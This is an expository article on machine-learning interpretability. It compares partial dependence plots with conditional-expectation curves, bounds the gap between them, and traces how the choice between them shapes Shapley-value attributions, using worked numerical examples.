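# Feature effects in machine learning: conditioning on observed values or intervening on them

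## Two ways to average a model's predictions

A feature-effect summary describes how a machine-learning model's predictions change with one of its inputs. For a linear regression, the summary is a single slope. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks have no single slope, so analysts plot a curve of the average prediction against the input. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the best-known curve of this kind, the partial dependence plot. Another curve averages the predictions only over the cases in which the input actually had the plotted value. The two curves are the same when the inputs are statistically independent. They can differ greatly when the inputs are correlated, and around 2019 researchers began to dispute which of them explains a model.

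The dispute borrows its vocabulary from the study of causes. Partial dependence resembles an intervention that sets an input to a value, while the conditional average resembles observing the input at that value. This language makes it easy to confuse what drives a model's output with what causes the outcome in the world. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, describe a study of pneumonia patients in which an algorithm learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern arose because an existing policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received better care. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, but without that care, asthmatics may well be more likely to die than other patients.

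### One model, two sets of weights

A learning algorithm fits a model f to a table of training data in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan application, and each column is a feature. Given a complete row of feature values, f returns a number such as a price or a probability. What follows does not depend on how f works inside.

When a model f has several features, plotting its predictions against one of them requires a decision about the others, because f needs a value for every feature. X_S denotes the feature of interest, or a small set of such features, and X_C denotes the remaining features, so a prediction is f(X_S, X_C). An analyst could fix X_C at one setting, perhaps that of a typical patient, but the shape of the curve may change with the setting. Averaging over many settings avoids choosing a single one arbitrarily, but the analyst must still decide which settings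 to include and in what proportions.

Partial dependence (PD) takes them in the proportions in which they occur among all cases:

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C

Here E is an average, and p(x_C) is the overall distribution of the remaining features. To estimate PD from a dataset, we set the feature of interest to x_S in every row, keep the other columns unchanged, run the model on the altered rows and average the results. We repeat this for each value on the axis.

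The conditional curve takes the settings in the proportions in which they occur among cases that have the plotted value:

M(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C | x_S) dx_C

The vertical bar means "given that". To estimate M, we keep only the rows in which the feature has the value x_S, leave them unchanged and average their predictions. Rows rarely share an exact value of a continuous feature, so *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) averages over the rows in a small neighbourhood of x_S. More refined smoothing methods follow the same idea.

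The two integrals average the same model and differ only in the weights. Friedman gave both and preferred PD, because the conditional weights let in "apparent dependencies" that come solely from associations between X_S and the other features. LMU Munich's *PDP and Correlated Features* points out that the conditional curve, not PD, shows the effect of X_S with the other features ignored. Ignoring X_C means plotting the predictions against X_S and drawing the average through the cloud of points. PD takes X_C into account row by row but disregards its association with X_S.

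### Ten rows worked through

Take a model with two binary features, f = 10x1 + 20x2, and a population in which the features usually agree.

| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Rows out of ten | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |

To compute the PD of x1 at 1, we set x1 to 1 in all ten rows. The model then predicts 30 for the five rows with x2 = 1 and 10 for the other five, so the average is 20. With x1 set to 0, it predicts 20 for the rows with x2 = 1 and 0 for the others, so the average is 10. PD therefore rises by 10 when x1 goes from 0 to 1, which equals the coefficient of x1 in the formula.

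The conditional curve at 1 is the average prediction over the five rows that already have x1 = 1. Four of these predictions are 30 and one is 10, so the average is 26. For the five rows with x1 = 0, four predictions are 0 and one is 20, so the average is 4. The curve therefore rises by 22, of which 10 comes from x1 itself and 12 from x2. The mean of x2 is 0.2 among the rows with x1 = 0 and 0.8 among the rows with x1 = 1, and multiplying this difference of 0.6 by the coefficient 20 gives 12.

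Both calculations are correct. If we draw a row at random and learn only that x1 = 1, the guess at the model's output with the smallest expected squared error is 26. If we instead draw a row at random, set x1 to 1 regardless of its original value, and run the model, the output averages 20.

If f(x) equals the true average outcome among cases with features x, then the conditional curve at x_S gives the true average outcome among cases with X_S = x_S. A second model, trained on plenty of data from the same population but given only x1, would predict 4 and 26. Apley compares the conditional curve to a regression of the outcome on one variable that leaves out the others, where the slope absorbs the influence of the omitted variables.

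A method meant to compute the PD can also return the conditional value. Friedman described a shortcut for decision trees, which reach a prediction by a sequence of yes-or-no splits. Where the tree splits on the feature of interest, the shortcut follows the branch that matches the plotted value. Where it splits on another feature, the shortcut follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that took it at that node. If the model above is written as a tree that splits on x2 first, half the rows go each way, and the shortcut gives 20 for x1 = 1, which is the PD. If the tree splits on x1 first, four of the five rows that reach the branch x1 = 1 go on to x2 = 1, and the shortcut gives 26, which is the conditional value. Two trees that compute the same function can therefore receive different "partial dependence" curves.

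### Individual curves, and the trouble with "marginal"

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting a separate curve for each row before averaging, and named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. The curve for row i is the function f(x_S, x_C(i)), where the feature of interest varies and the remaining features stay at that row's own values. The PD curve is the pointwise average of the ICE curves. In the ten-row example, five ICE curves run from 0 to 10 and five from 20 to 30, so the PD curve runs from 10 to 20.

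Individual curves can show opposite effects that cancel out in an average. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome falls by 5 for each unit of X2 when a third feature, X3, is negative and rises by 5 otherwise. The PD curve for X2 was almost flat, although the fitted model responded strongly to X2 in every case. The ICE plot showed some lines rising and others falling. The features in this simulation were independent, so the conditional curve would have been flat too; switching from one set of weights to the other does not recover differences lost by averaging.

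The "conditional" in individual conditional expectation (ICE) refers to holding one row's other features fixed while the feature of interest varies. ICE curves ignore which values of X_C tend to occur with a given x_S, so they are interventional, like PD, rather than conditional in the sense used here.

The word "marginal" is more confusing, since writers apply it to both curves. The conditional curve is often called a "marginal plot" or "M-plot" because it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome and X_S, with the other features integrated out. Apley notes that the R package gbm uses "marginal plot" for PD, presumably because PD averages over the marginal (overall) distribution of X_C. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes the marginal plot as the conditional variant of the PD plot,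 while *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses "marginal expectation" for PD. Readers can tell which curve a writer means by checking the formula.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

The terms "observational" and "interventional" come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Its basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram with one node per variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A is a direct cause of B. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable also has an equation that gives its value as a function of its direct causes and random noise.

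Three arrangements of arrows matter for later arguments:

- A confounder is a common cause, X ← Z → Y. Age raises both blood pressure and the risk of death, so the two would go together to some extent even if blood pressure did no harm. Comparing people of the same age removes that part of the association.
- A mediator lies on the way from cause to effect, X → Z → Y. In the pneumonia data, asthma led to intensive care and intensive care to survival. Comparing only patients who received the same care would remove this route, and with it part of the total effect of asthma.
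- A collider is a common effect, X → Z ← Y. Fire and burnt toast both set off a smoke alarm. They may be unrelated in general, but among the occasions when the alarm rang, ruling out toast makes fire more likely. Selecting on a collider creates an association where none existed.

Holding a third variable fixed can therefore remove a spurious association, block part of a real effect, or introduce a new distortion. The arrows in the causal graph determine which of these happens, and Pearl's back-door criterion is a way to test for this using the graph.

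The do-operator expresses an intervention. do(X = x) deletes every arrow that points into X, sets X to x, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Variables downstream of X still depend on it, but X no longer depends on its usual causes. Zhao and Hastie illustrate the difference from conditioning with students whose grades depend on the hours they studied. A teacher can regress hours on grades to estimate how long a student studied, and E[hours | grade = g] rises with g. But handing out extra points doesn't change how long anyone studied, so E[hours | do(grade = g)] is the same for every g.

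The link with PD appears in a graph that Janzing and colleagues use. A hidden common cause makes the features X1, X2 and X3 move together, and all three influence an outcome Y. Observing X1 = x1 changes what one should expect of X2 and X3. Setting X1 to x1 does not, since the intervention cuts X1 off from the common cause and leaves the relation between X2 and X3 intact. Hence

E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | x1, x2, x3] p(x2, x3) dx2 dx3

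The weights are the overall distribution of the other features, as in PD. If we replace Y with a model's output, the right-hand side is the PD of X1.

That resemblance is why *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls PD the "interventional conditional expectation" and writes it with a do-operator. It calls the other quantity the "observational conditional expectation", so the word "conditional" doesn't distinguish them. *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2023) calls the PD version "unconditional", which is clearer, and mentions "interventional" as a synonym.

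*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" in a second, incompatible sense, reserving it for drawing the remaining features from p(x_C | do(x_S)), according to the causal structure of the data. Whether this agrees with PD depends on how the features are causally related in the real world. Suppose that in the ten-row example x1 causes x2 and nothing else links them. If we set the real-world feature x1 to 1, x2 would be 1 in 80 per cent of cases, and the average prediction would be 26. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation instead, x2 would still be 1 in only half the cases, and the average would be 20. The ten rows are compatible with both causal structures. PD is 20 in either case, because it changes only the value of x1 given to the model and leaves x2 as observed.

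### From curves to Shapley values

The same choice of weights arises in explaining a single prediction, such as the refusal of a particular loan. A popular approach takes the difference between that prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. It treats the features as players in a cooperative game and uses the Shapley value, a rule for distributing a joint cost or gain among the players who produced it.

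The rule needs a value function v(S), which assigns a number to every set of features S. Line the features up in some order and let them join one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the amount by which v changes when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. For n features this comes to

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

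Game theory gives the rule for computing Shapley values from v, but the user must choose v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes v(S) as "the prediction when only features in S are observed", but the model needs a value for every feature, so the missing ones must be filled in. One option is to average over their overall distribution, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)], which is the PD function for S evaluated at the case in question. Another is to average over cases that match on S, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which is the conditional curve for S. A one-feature plot shows v for a single feature across all its values, while a Shapley value combines v for many sets at a single case. An argument for one kind of averaging in the plot is therefore, at least initially, an argument for the same kind in the attribution.

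For the case (1,1) in the ten-row example, the model predicts 30 and the average prediction is 15, so there are 15 points to divide.

| Features in S | v(S) with PD | v(S) with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15 | 15 |
| x1 | 20 | 26 |
| x2 | 25 | 28 |
| x1 and x2 | 30 | 30 |

With PD, x1 adds 5 whether it joins first (from 15 to 20) or second (from 25 to 30), and x2 adds 10 either way, so their Shapley values are 5 and 10. Chen and colleagues note that for any linear model, the PD version of the Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Here that gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 for x1 and 20 × 0.5 = 10 for x2.

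With conditioning, each feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. Adding x1 contributes 11 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 6.5. Adding x2 contributes 13 or 4, for an average of 8.5. The total is 15, as with PD, but conditioning moves 1.5 points from x2 to x1. When x1 comes first, conditioning on it raises the expected value of x2 from 0.5 to 0.8, which adds to x1's contribution 6 points that PD would attribute to x2. When x2 comes first, its contribution likewise includes 3 points that PD would attribute to x1. Averaged over the two orders, x1 gains 3 points and loses 1.5.

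Estimating the conditional version from data takes more care. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) studied the direct method, which averages f over the training rows that match the case on every feature in S. When each measurement in the case is unique, no other row matches it on even one feature. The first feature added to S then moves v all the way to the final prediction, and later features add nothing. Every feature comes first equally often, so all of them receive the same Shapley value regardless of the model. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a diabetes dataset with ten features and 442 patients is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar rows prevents it, but they found that the attributions then changed with the definition of "similar".

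Much of the present confusion goes back to SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the method that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined its value function by conditioning. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they then assumed that the features were independent and averaged over the overall distribution instead, so the values they computed were based on PD. In some accounts the substitute is now the norm. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, state that the value function is "typically the PD function". *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional version, treats the substitution as a defect because it ignores the dependence between features. Janzing and colleagues hold that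 the substitute is the right quantity and that the conditional definition was the mistake.

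## When the two curves agree and how far apart they can be

In the ten-row example, the conditional curve is 26 at x1 = 1 and the PD curve is 20, a gap of 6. Because the two curves differ only in their weights, the gap between them has an exact formula for any model.

### The gap as a covariance

Subtracting the definition of PD from that of the conditional curve gives

M(x_S) − PD(x_S) = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) [p(x_C | x_S) − p(x_C)] dx_C

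Now let w(x_C) = p(x_C | x_S) / p(x_C). This density ratio tells us how common a setting of the remaining features is among cases with the plotted value, relative to how common it is overall. A ratio of 2 means twice as common, and a ratio of 0 means that the setting never occurs together with x_S. The bracket equals (w − 1) p(x_C), so

M(x_S) − PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C) w(X_C)] − E[f(x_S, X_C)]

where both averages run over the overall distribution of X_C. The average of w over that distribution is 1, because p(x_C | x_S) integrates to 1. We can therefore multiply the last term by E[w] without changing it, and the right-hand side becomes the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance:

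M(x_S) − PD(x_S) = Cov( f(x_S, X_C), w(X_C) )

The conditional curve lies above PD at x_S if the values of X_C that raise the prediction are unusually common among cases with X_S = x_S, and below PD if they are unusually rare.

In the ten-row example, x2 is 1 in half of all cases but in 80 per cent of the cases with x1 = 1, so the ratio w is 1.6 for x2 = 1 and 0.4 for x2 = 0. With x1 set to 1, the predictions are 30 and 10. They differ from their mean of 20 by 10 and −10, and the ratios differ from their mean of 1 by 0.6 and −0.6. The covariance is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−10) × (−0.6) = 6, which equals the difference between the conditional value of 26 and the PD value of 20. At x1 = 0 the two ratios are swapped and the covariance is −6, so the conditional value is 4 where PD is 10.

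The formula assumes that the density ratio exists. It always does for discrete features, because any setting that occurs in a subset of the cases also occurs in the full set. For continuous features, it may not. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, the first determines the second, so the conditional distribution of the second is a single point and has no density. We can still compute both averages and their difference, but we cannot write the difference as a covariance with w.

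### Conditions for agreement

The curves agree at x_S exactly when this covariance is zero. For some data distributions it is zero for every model, but otherwise whether it is zero depends on the model.

If X_S is independent of X_C, every setting of the remaining features is as common among cases with the plotted value as it is overall, so w = 1 throughout. Because a constant has zero covariance with any variable, the curves agree for every model and at every value. This holds even if the remaining features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues simulated the model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 with three normally distributed features, and in one version only x2 and x3 were correlated. In that version, the two curves for x1 coincide however strong the correlation is, but the two curves for x2 differ, and so do the two for x3.

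X_S has to be independent of the remaining features taken together, and checking them one at a time can miss a dependence. Suppose we toss two fair coins, record the results as x1 and x2, and let x3 be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Then x1 is independent of x2 and of x3 separately. Now take a model that does not use x1 and predicts 1 when x2 and x3 differ and 0 when they match. Because x2 and x3 differ exactly when x1 = 1, the conditional curve for x1 jumps from 0 to 1, while PD stays at 0.5.

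The two curves can disagree even when the model ignores X_S. If the model ignores X_C, both curves equal f(x_S), because f(x_S, X_C) is then constant for any given x_S.

Between these extremes are additive models, which have the form f = g(x_S) + h(x_C). At a given x_S the term g is a constant and drops out of the covariance, leaving

M(x_S) − PD(x_S) = E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S] − E[h(X_C)]

The curves agree everywhere if the mean of h(X_C) is the same at every value of X_S. This condition is much weaker than independence, since the spread and shape of the distribution of X_C may change with x_S as long as the mean of h(X_C) does not.

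For example, let X1 be a standard normal variable (mean 0, variance 1), and let X2, given X1 = x1, be normal with mean 0 and variance x1². The features are dependent because X2 varies more when X1 is farther from zero. For the model f = x1 + x2, both curves for x1 are the line x1, because the mean of X2 is zero whatever X1 is. For f = x1 + x2², the conditional curve is x1 + x1², while PD is x1 + 1, since X2² has an overall mean of 1. The conditional curve minus PD is x1² − 1. It is zero at x1 = ±1, equals −1 at x1 = 0 and reaches 3 at x1 = 2. The data are the same in both cases, so the model determines whether the curves agree here. The features are also uncorrelated, so zero correlation does not ensure agreement either.

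Sarpong and Commey write that the two value functions agree "only when features are mutually independent", and that otherwise they yield different Shapley values. This is correct as a statement about all models at once, but too strong for a particular model. With f = x1 + x2 and the features just described, the curves for x2 also agree, because X1 is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever X2 is, so both value functions give the same Shapley values. To see why the claim holds for all models at once, take any set A of settings of X_C and a model that outputs 1 inside A and 0 outside. Its PD is the overall probability of A, and its conditional curve is the probability of A given x_S. If these are equal for every A and every x_S, then X_S and X_C are independent by definition. If this is true for every choice of X_S, the features are mutually independent.

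A gap between the curves that is too large to be estimation error therefore shows that the feature depends on the others. But agreement does not prove that the features are independent, because this model may not respond to the way they are dependent. Even when the curves agree, neither is necessarily a causal effect in the world.

### What each curve recovers from the model

When the curves disagree, one way to choose between them is to try them on models whose structure we already know. Friedman did this when introducing PD. Suppose that the model is additive, f = g(x_S) + h(x_C). Averaging over the overall distribution of X_C gives

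PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)]

which is g plus a constant. If the model is multiplicative, f = g(x_S) × h(x_C), the result is g(x_S) × E[h(X_C)], which is g times a constant. In both cases PD shows the shape of g however strongly the features depend on each other. The conditional curve gives g(x_S) + E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S] or g(x_S) × E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S]. What was a constant is now a function of x_S, and it bends the curve. According to Zhao and Hastie, this recovery property was what motivated PD in the first place.

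Friedman added that the conditional curve would not return g unless X_S and X_C were independent. The example with changing variance shows that this condition can be relaxed, because it is enough for the mean of h to stay constant as x_S changes. But an analyst rarely has reason to expect a constant mean without independence.

The recovery works because PD compares each row with itself. When the feature of interest moves from one value to another, PD changes by the average over rows of f(new value, x_C) − f(old value, x_C), where each row keeps its own x_C. In an additive model, h(x_C) appears in both terms and cancels. The conditional curve instead compares rows that have the new value with different rows that have the old one, so the h(x_C) terms don't cancel. In *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, Chang and Chang (2025) write both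 PD and accumulated local effects (ALE), a later alternative, as running totals of within-row differences, with ALE using fewer rows in each step.

In a simulation by Apley, the conditional curves failed to separate the effects of two features in an additive model. In each of the 200 cases, x1 and x2 were almost equal, and the outcome was x1 + x2², so the true effect of x1 is a straight line and that of x2 is a parabola. A decision tree fitted to these data gave nearly identical conditional curves for the two features, each a mixture of the line and the parabola. This agrees with the formula, because when x1 and x2 are nearly equal, the mean of x2² given x1 is close to x1², and both curves are close to x + x².

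How useful the recovery argument is depends on how often fitted models are close to additive or multiplicative. Friedman fitted models to two real datasets, and an additive model did nearly as well as one with interactions on only one of them. That dataset consisted of 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area, with income to be predicted from 13 other answers. Boosted trees with a single split each, which can only produce an additive model, had an average error of 0.60 relative to the best constant guess. Larger trees, which allow features to interact, reduced this only to 0.59. For a model like this, the PD plots of the individual features describe the whole function. The other dataset held chemical measurements of 13,317 garnets, with titanium content to be predicted. Here the additive model had a relative error of 0.58, and trees with one more leaf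 reduced it to 0.48. Gallium and zirconium interacted strongly, so that the prediction hardly responded to either when the other was at its lowest values.

A curve for gallium alone cannot fully describe such a model. Friedman's remedy was to put interacting features into X_S together and plot PD as a surface over both. To check whether a choice of X_S is suitable, he also proposed computing the PD of X_S and the PD of X_C and seeing how closely their sum or product tracks the model's predictions.

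In the multiplicative case, PD recovers a feature's term only up to a factor, and that factor can be zero. Apley considers f = x1x2, where both features are standard normal with correlation r. The PD of x1 is flat at zero because the mean of x2 is zero, even though the prediction changes with x1 for almost every case. The conditional curve is r x1², although f has no squared term. Apley doubts that multiplicative recovery is even desirable when the features are dependent, and argues that no one-feature curve should be read on its own when the interaction is this strong. Friedman's argument is therefore stronger in the additive case, where it shows that PD returns the correct term of the fitted model, but not that the model has learned the correct term.

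### Correlated normal features

Linear models with normal features make the size of the distortion easy to calculate. Let f = b1x1 + b2x2, where both features are standard normal and have correlation r. The mean of X2 is zero overall and r x1 among cases with X1 = x1. Hence

PD(x1) = b1x1

M(x1) = b1x1 + b2 r x1 = (b1 + r b2) x1

PD has slope b1, the coefficient of x1 in the model. The conditional curve has slope b1 + r b2, which adds the part of x2's contribution that x1 predicts. The two slopes can have opposite signs. For example, if b1 = −1, b2 = 2 and r = 0.8, PD has slope −1 and the conditional curve has slope 0.6. If b1 = −r b2, the conditional curve is flat even though the model uses x1.

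With more features, the extra terms add up. If every pair of features in the earlier model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 has the same correlation r, the conditional slopes are 1 + 5r, 2 + 4r and 3 + 3r. At r = 0.8 they are 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, whereas the PD slopes are 1, 2 and 3. The conditional curves correctly describe how the average prediction differs between cases with high and low values of each feature, but someone who looked only at them would wrongly think that the model's three coefficients were about equal.

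### A bound on the gap

Outside such simple models the gap rarely has a neat formula, but we can bound it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. Applied to the covariance above, it gives

|M(x_S) − PD(x_S)| ≤ sd( f(x_S, X_C) ) × sd( w(X_C) )

Since w has mean 1, its variance is

E[(w − 1)²] = ∫ [p(x_C | x_S) − p(x_C)]² / p(x_C) dx_C

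This quantity is the chi-square divergence of the conditional distribution from the overall one. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The gap is therefore at most the standard deviation of f(x_S, X_C) times the square root of this divergence.

The standard deviation of f depends on the model and is the spread of the individual (ICE) curves at x_S. It is easy to obtain because it can be computed from the predictions already made for a PD plot. If all the ICE curves pass close to one another at x_S, the two averages cannot differ much there unless the divergence is very large. The divergence depends only on the data and is much harder to estimate when there are many remaining features.

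For two standard normal features with correlation r, the divergence at x1 works out as

χ²(x1) = exp( r²x1² / (1 + r²) ) / √(1 − r⁴) − 1

In the linear model, the standard deviation of f(x1, X2) is the absolute value of b2. At r = 0.8 and x1 = 1, the divergence is about 0.92 and its square root is about 0.96. For positive b2, the gap is therefore 0.8 b2 and the bound is about 0.96 b2, which is only a fifth larger. The bound is looser elsewhere on the axis.

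| x1 | Gap divided by b2 | Bound divided by b2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 6.53 |

At x1 = 0 the gap is zero but the bound is not. Among cases with x1 = 0, the mean of X2 is still zero, but its variance is 0.36 instead of 1. This does not affect the gap for a linear model, whose average prediction depends only on the mean of X2, but adding the term b2x2² would make the gap −0.64 b2. At x1 = 3 the bound is loose because it must hold for every model with the same spread of predictions, including one whose prediction increases linearly with w. For that model the gap equals the bound, so no smaller bound can be built from the same two quantities. The ten-row example also reaches its bound, 10 × 0.6 = 6, because x2 takes only two values, so any two quantities that depend on x2 alone are linearly related.

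The bound becomes useless under very strong dependence, because the divergence goes to infinity as r approaches 1, while the gap in the linear model only approaches b2x1. If the predictions have a limited range, as probabilities do, a safer bound on the gap is the range of f(x_S, X_C) multiplied by the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is never more than 1, and it exists even when the density ratio does not. In the ten-row example, the range is 20 and the distance is 0.3, which again gives exactly 6.

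### Why Shapley values need more than one matching curve

The PD and conditional curves in a feature-effect plot need to agree for only one choice of X_S, whereas a Shapley value combines v(S) over every set of features S. The PD and conditional versions of v(S) always agree on the empty set, where both equal the average prediction, and on the full set, where both equal the prediction being explained. With ten features, they can differ on the other 1,022 subsets.

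With only two features the consequences are simple to work out. Writing out the Shapley formula for x1 with each value function and subtracting, we find that

conditional value − PD value = ½ × (gap for x1 − gap for x2)

where each gap is the difference between the two curves for that feature at the case in question. In the ten-row example the gaps at (1,1) are 6 and 3, and half of their difference is the 1.5 points that conditioning moved from x2 to x1. Even if the two curves for x1 coincide, its Shapley value will change with the value function when the curves for x2 do not.

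Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional Shapley value of x1 in a linear model with two standardised features. In the notation used above it is

φ1 = b1x1 + (r/2)(b2x1 − b1x2)

The first term is the PD version. The second is half the difference between the two gaps, r b2x1 for x1 and r b1x2 for x2, though Rozenfeld finds it difficult to interpret. It is zero when b2x1 = b1x2, so the two Shapley values can be equal for a particular case even though the two curves for each feature differ there. This agreement disappears when x1 or x2 changes slightly.

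With three features, the Shapley values can differ even when all the single-feature curves match. Let f = x1x2x3, where the features are standard normal, x2 and x3 have correlation 0.6, and x1 is independent of both. The PD and conditional curves are both 0.6x1 for x1, and both are zero everywhere for x2 and x3. At the point (1,1,1), the model predicts 1.

| Features in S | v(S) with PD | v(S) with conditioning |
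|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x2 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x1 and x3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1 |

The differences are in the pairs that contain x1. When x1 and x2 are both known to be 1, the prediction depends on x3, whose mean is 0 overall but 0.6 among cases with x2 = 1. The Shapley values are about 0.53 for x1 and 0.23 for each of the others with PD, and about 0.73 and 0.13 with conditioning. An analyst who compared the two curves for every feature would find no difference, and so would have no warning that the Shapley values differ.

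Linear models are easier to handle but have the same requirement. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives both versions for a linear model with any number of features. Only the conditional version contains the mean of each feature given various subsets of the others. If the features are independent, these conditional means equal the ordinary means and the two versions are the same.

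Full independence is rare in real data, but features often fall into groups that depend only weakly on each other. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, use this to make the choice between the two value functions matter less. They treat each group as a single player. If the groups are independent, any collection of groups is independent of the remaining ones, so the two value functions agree on every coalition of groups. In the example with three features, x1 would be one player and the pair x2 and x3 the other, and both value functions give 0.8 to x1 and 0.2 to the pair. Grouping also cuts the number of coalitions from 2 to the power of the number of features to 2 to the power of the number of groups, but the explanation no longer separates x2 from x3.

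Adding up the values of individual features within a group can still give different sums with PD and conditioning. In the same example, the sum for x2 and x3 is about 0.47 with PD and 0.27 with conditioning. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two sums are equal if the groups are independent and the model is additive across them. The model f = x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 meets both conditions when only x2 and x3 are correlated. For the case (1,1,1) with a correlation of 0.8, PD gives x2 and x3 the values 2 and 3, conditioning gives them 2.4 and 2.6, and both pairs add up to 5.

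## The argument for intervening on a model's inputs

The gap formula measures how far PD and the conditional curve differ, but it can't be used to decide which of them explains a model. Janzing and colleagues argue that PD is the explanation, because an explanation should describe what happens to the output when someone sets an input. They wrote about Shapley values, but their argument also covers one-feature curves. It applies to any model, whereas Friedman's recovery argument works best for additive ones.

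### From four premises to partial dependence

The argument rests on four premises.

1. An explanation of a prediction concerns the model's output, not the outcome in the world.
2. The model's inputs are distinct from the real-world features that they record.
3. The inputs alone cause the output.
4. Dropping a feature means leaving its input at its usual distribution.

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure and types it into a form, which a model uses to compute a risk score. The number on the form normally matches the patient's blood pressure. But if the nurse types a different number, the score changes without any change in the patient. Intervening on an input means changing it in this way.

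To derive PD from the premises, let W1, …, Wn be the real-world features and X1, …, Xn the inputs. The equations are

Xj = Wj for every j

output = f(X1, …, Xn)

and the real-world features may influence one another in any way. The intervention do(X_S = x_S) replaces the equation of each input in S with a constant. The real-world features lie upstream of the inputs, so they stay as they were. The remaining inputs still copy their real-world features, so X_C keeps its overall distribution p(x_C), including any dependence among the remaining features themselves. The output becomes f(x_S, X_C), and its average is

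E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C = E[f(x_S, X_C)]

which is the PD function. If we merely observe that X_S = x_S, every equation stays in place, and the average output is the conditional curve.

This derivation uses only one fact about the world, p(x_C), which the analyst can estimate from the data. It holds whether smoking raises blood pressure or a third factor raises both. It holds even if the outcome causes a feature. Flu causes fever, for example, but when a program diagnoses flu from a temperature reading, the reading causes the diagnosis.

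The back-door criterion leads to the same formula. Every path that could confound X_S with the output runs back through the real-world features and then forward through X_C, so adjusting for X_C blocks it. In a medical study, this adjustment requires patients with each combination of values, but a model gives an output for any combination, even one that no patient has. Critics doubt that such outputs mean much.

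### A feature that the model never uses

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 in half the cases. The model is f = x1, so it never uses x2. The table gives v(S) for a case with value x1.

| Features in S | v(S) with PD | v(S) with conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | x1 | x1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | x1 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 | x1 |

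The two versions differ only in the row for x2 alone. Anyone who observes x2 also knows x1, so the conditional average is x1. Setting the input x2 leaves the input x1 at its usual distribution, so the PD value stays at 1/2.

With conditioning, x2 therefore contributes x1 − 1/2 if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is x1/2 − 1/4. This is 1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0, the same as the Shapley value of x1. With PD, x2 is assigned zero and x1 is assigned the whole difference from the average, x1 − 1/2.

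The effect also occurs when the features are imperfectly correlated. In the ten-row population, the features agree in 80 per cent of cases. For the model f = x1 at (1,1), conditioning gives x1 a value of 0.35 and x2, which the model ignores, a value of 0.15.

Conditioning can even rank a feature the model doesn't use first. In the earlier coin example, the model uses only x2 and x3, but its output always equals x1. For a case with x1 = 1, conditioning gives a Shapley value of 1/3 to x1 and only 1/12 each to x2 and x3. PD gives 0 to x1 and 1/4 each to x2 and x3.

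Sundararajan and Najmi had already found the same behaviour without using causal language. They fitted a linear model to their diabetes data with a method that sets weak coefficients to zero, and the model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditioning still gave the other seven nonzero values. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it relies on a forbidden feature.

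### Which function the axioms describe

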